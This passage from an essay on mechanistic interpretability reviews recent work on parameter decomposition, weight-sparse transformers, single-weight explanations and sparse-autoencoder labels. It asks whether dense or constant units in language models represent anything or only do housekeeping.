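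For every token, a separate network estimates how necessary each subcomponent is, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training is designed to keep these values low while preserving the model's predictions, even when the supposedly unnecessary subcomponents are wholly or partly removed in any combination. The method tests random combinations and also searches for the most damaging ones.

This rules out some of the arbitrary divisions that SAEs and transcoders can make. When Bushnaq and colleagues increased the number of available subcomponents eightfold, the number in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000, while the number of active transcoder latents grew almost in proportion to dictionary size.

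The method also distinguishes when a component responds from when its response matters to the model's output. One query subcomponent in the second layer responds strongly to most forms of "to be" and similar verbs, but it usually matters only when the verb follows a word like "it" or "there", as in "there is". Its strongest examples would suggest the broader label. A query affects attention only if it matches a key, and the keys that match this one respond to words like "it" and "there", so its strong response to verbs in other contexts is a by-product.

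Dense units remain in this decomposition. The model needs one query subcomponent in that layer on 96.7% of tokens and one key subcomponent on 99.8%. Since both matter on nearly every token, no pattern in the text could explain when they matter, so Bushnaq and colleagues looked at how the two interact. The interaction is strong between nearby tokens and weak or negative between distant ones, and it is spread over several attention heads. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had attended strongly to them, while removing any other query subcomponent made no visible difference. The pair makes the model attend to the tokens just before the current one.

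That clearly explains what two very dense units do without referring to anything they represent. Whether the model needs them on a given token carries only about 0.21 bits of information for the query and 0.02 bits for the key. Their strength could carry more, which one could test by fixing each unit at its average strength. If the model did just as well with these constants, the pair would be good candidates for housekeeping. Bushnaq and colleagues don't report such a test.

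Bushnaq and colleagues found another candidate in the last layer while studying how the model closes an angle bracket. The model gave the closing bracket a probability of 0.547. Removing all but one of the relevant attention output subcomponents in that layer lowered this only to 0.498, but removing the remaining one essentially destroyed the prediction. They call this one a "bias" subcomponent and think it probably sets the usual size of activations, since it strongly affects many later units. If so, it resembles the directions that add length to an activation, but this interpretation rests on one example.

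Some other unlabelled subcomponents also follow position. Two query subcomponents tend to activate just after the first token, and three key subcomponents usually matter only on the first few tokens. The automatic labels did not capture the pattern in the two query subcomponents.

How much the decomposition leaves out depends on which subcomponents are switched on. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the model's loss, and also how much of the original training it would take to reach the same loss:

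| Subcomponents in use | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed ones in full, random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with any estimated importance | 2.94 | 12% |

The full set of subcomponents loses little, but the short list for each token, about 205 on average, performs like a model that has had an eighth of the training. The subcomponents that the method marks as unneeded must therefore contribute something. They can also do a lot of harm in the wrong combination. A 20-step search for damaging combinations produced a KL divergence of 0.83, and a 320-step search produced 40. Nobody has worked out what this remainder consists of.

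Short explanations can also look better than they are. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Six subcomponents alone raise this to 0.895. They carry the information that a princess is female and that a pronoun may follow "lost". But the probability falls below 0.0005 under the most damaging removals the method finds. An explanation that holds up better under such removals needs 150 subcomponents, and Bushnaq and colleagues don't try to interpret them all. Many may suppress other predictions.

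### Training models that are easier to decompose

Researchers can also train a model to be simpler from the start. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then looked for the smallest part of the model, or circuit, that could do it. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss.

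One circuit determines whether the model closes a Python list with one bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens, and this average measures nesting depth. The head's queries are close to zero and its keys are constant, so every token gets the same weight. A second head compares the depth with an attention sink and responds only if the depth is high enough.

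The depth signal is a good example of a representation, because it can be wrong in a predictable way. Two open brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but in 40 tokens they give 0.05, so a long nested list can look like a flat one. Gao and colleagues predicted this mistake from the circuit, and both the model and ordinary models of similar ability made it.

The constant keys, by contrast, have a function in the circuit, but their values never change and so carry no information about the list. Another circuit, which matches opening and closing quotation marks, relies on a query that is constant across its task. We understand what these parts do, so even a fully understood circuit can contain parts that have a function without representing anything. However, they may be constant only on these tasks, and a model with ordinary weights might perform the tasks differently.

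The measure of circuit size leaves out units that stay constant. Gao and colleagues remove a unit by fixing it at its average value over the training text. If the unit was already constant, this changes nothing, so the circuit works just as well when the unit isn't counted as part of it. The number of units in a circuit therefore can't show how much the model relies on constant units. The method has also produced only small, inefficient models so far, and work on connecting a sparse model to an existing ordinary one to help explain the ordinary model is still preliminary.

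Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether single weights in weight-sparse transformers have a describable purpose. They removed a weight, showed a language model the places where predictions changed most, and had it write a rule for when the weight matters. They tested the rule by restoring the weight only where it applied, and then only where it didn't. For example, removing a weight might raise the loss by 0.010. If restoring it only where the rule applies cuts that increase to 0.002, and restoring it only elsewhere cuts it to 0.008, the rule accounts for 80% of the effect, above the pass mark of 75%.

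On new text, 15% of the nonzero weights in one of Gao and colleagues' sparse models reliably passed the test, as did 9.6% in another sparse model. The figures for two ordinary models were 1.5% and 0.4%. Sparse training helps, but most weights remain unexplained even in the sparse models.

Some of the weights may be unexplained by definition. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim reject any rule that applies to more than half of all tokens, because the rule "always" would otherwise get a perfect score for every weight. This is sensible if the aim is to find specific meanings, but it means a weight that matters everywhere can't pass. They don't appear to report how many weights failed for this reason, so we can't use the 85% that failed in the best model to estimate how common housekeeping is.

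### Labels for models that have learned nothing

A decomposition can give more directions convincing labels without finding more representations. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. They had a language model label 100 latents from each SAE and scored the labels by fuzzing. The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest models and were further apart in the smallest.

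As a control, they gave every token a new random vector each time it appeared. Scores then fell almost to chance. A label's score therefore measures whether a latent has a consistent relationship with the text. But a random network can preserve such a relationship without having learned anything. If "cat" always enters as the same vector, later activations on "cat" will tend to be similar, and an SAE can learn a latent for them.

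Heap and colleagues did find that latents in the random models tended to fire on one or a few particular tokens at every depth, whereas latents in the trained models became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. So trained models probably do have more abstract latents, but the usual scores don't measure abstraction.

A latent for "cat" in a random network carries information, so it passes the first of the four tests. But the network hasn't been trained to use that information, so there is no reason to call the latent a representation. A good label for a latent in a trained model is likewise evidence that it passes the first test, but the other three tests still require experiments.

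Experiments that randomise part of the SAE instead of the model give similar reason for caution. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found that this barely lowers interpretability scores. The partly randomised SAEs scored 0.69, against 0.72 for fully trained ones, when a few latents had to identify a concept, and 0.73 against 0.72 when researchers used latents to edit the model's behaviour. Even a successful edit is therefore weak evidence that a latent matches one of the model's own features.

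A label can also be wrong because the examples it is based on are too narrow. In its April 2025 update, Anthropic reported on a feature whose displayed examples seemed to be about making bombs. The feature fired more strongly on the username "bombayrocks" than on any of those examples. The public text used for the display was not varied enough to show the broader pattern.

The random-model experiment provides little evidence about dense latents in particular, because Heap and colleagues scored only 100 latents per SAE. Even in the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, where roughly 105 of 16,000 latents are dense, a sample of 100 would contain fewer than one on average. It would be easy to also count the dense latents in SAEs trained on random models. If some kind of dense latent were as common there as in SAEs for trained models, the language model's training would not be needed to explain it.
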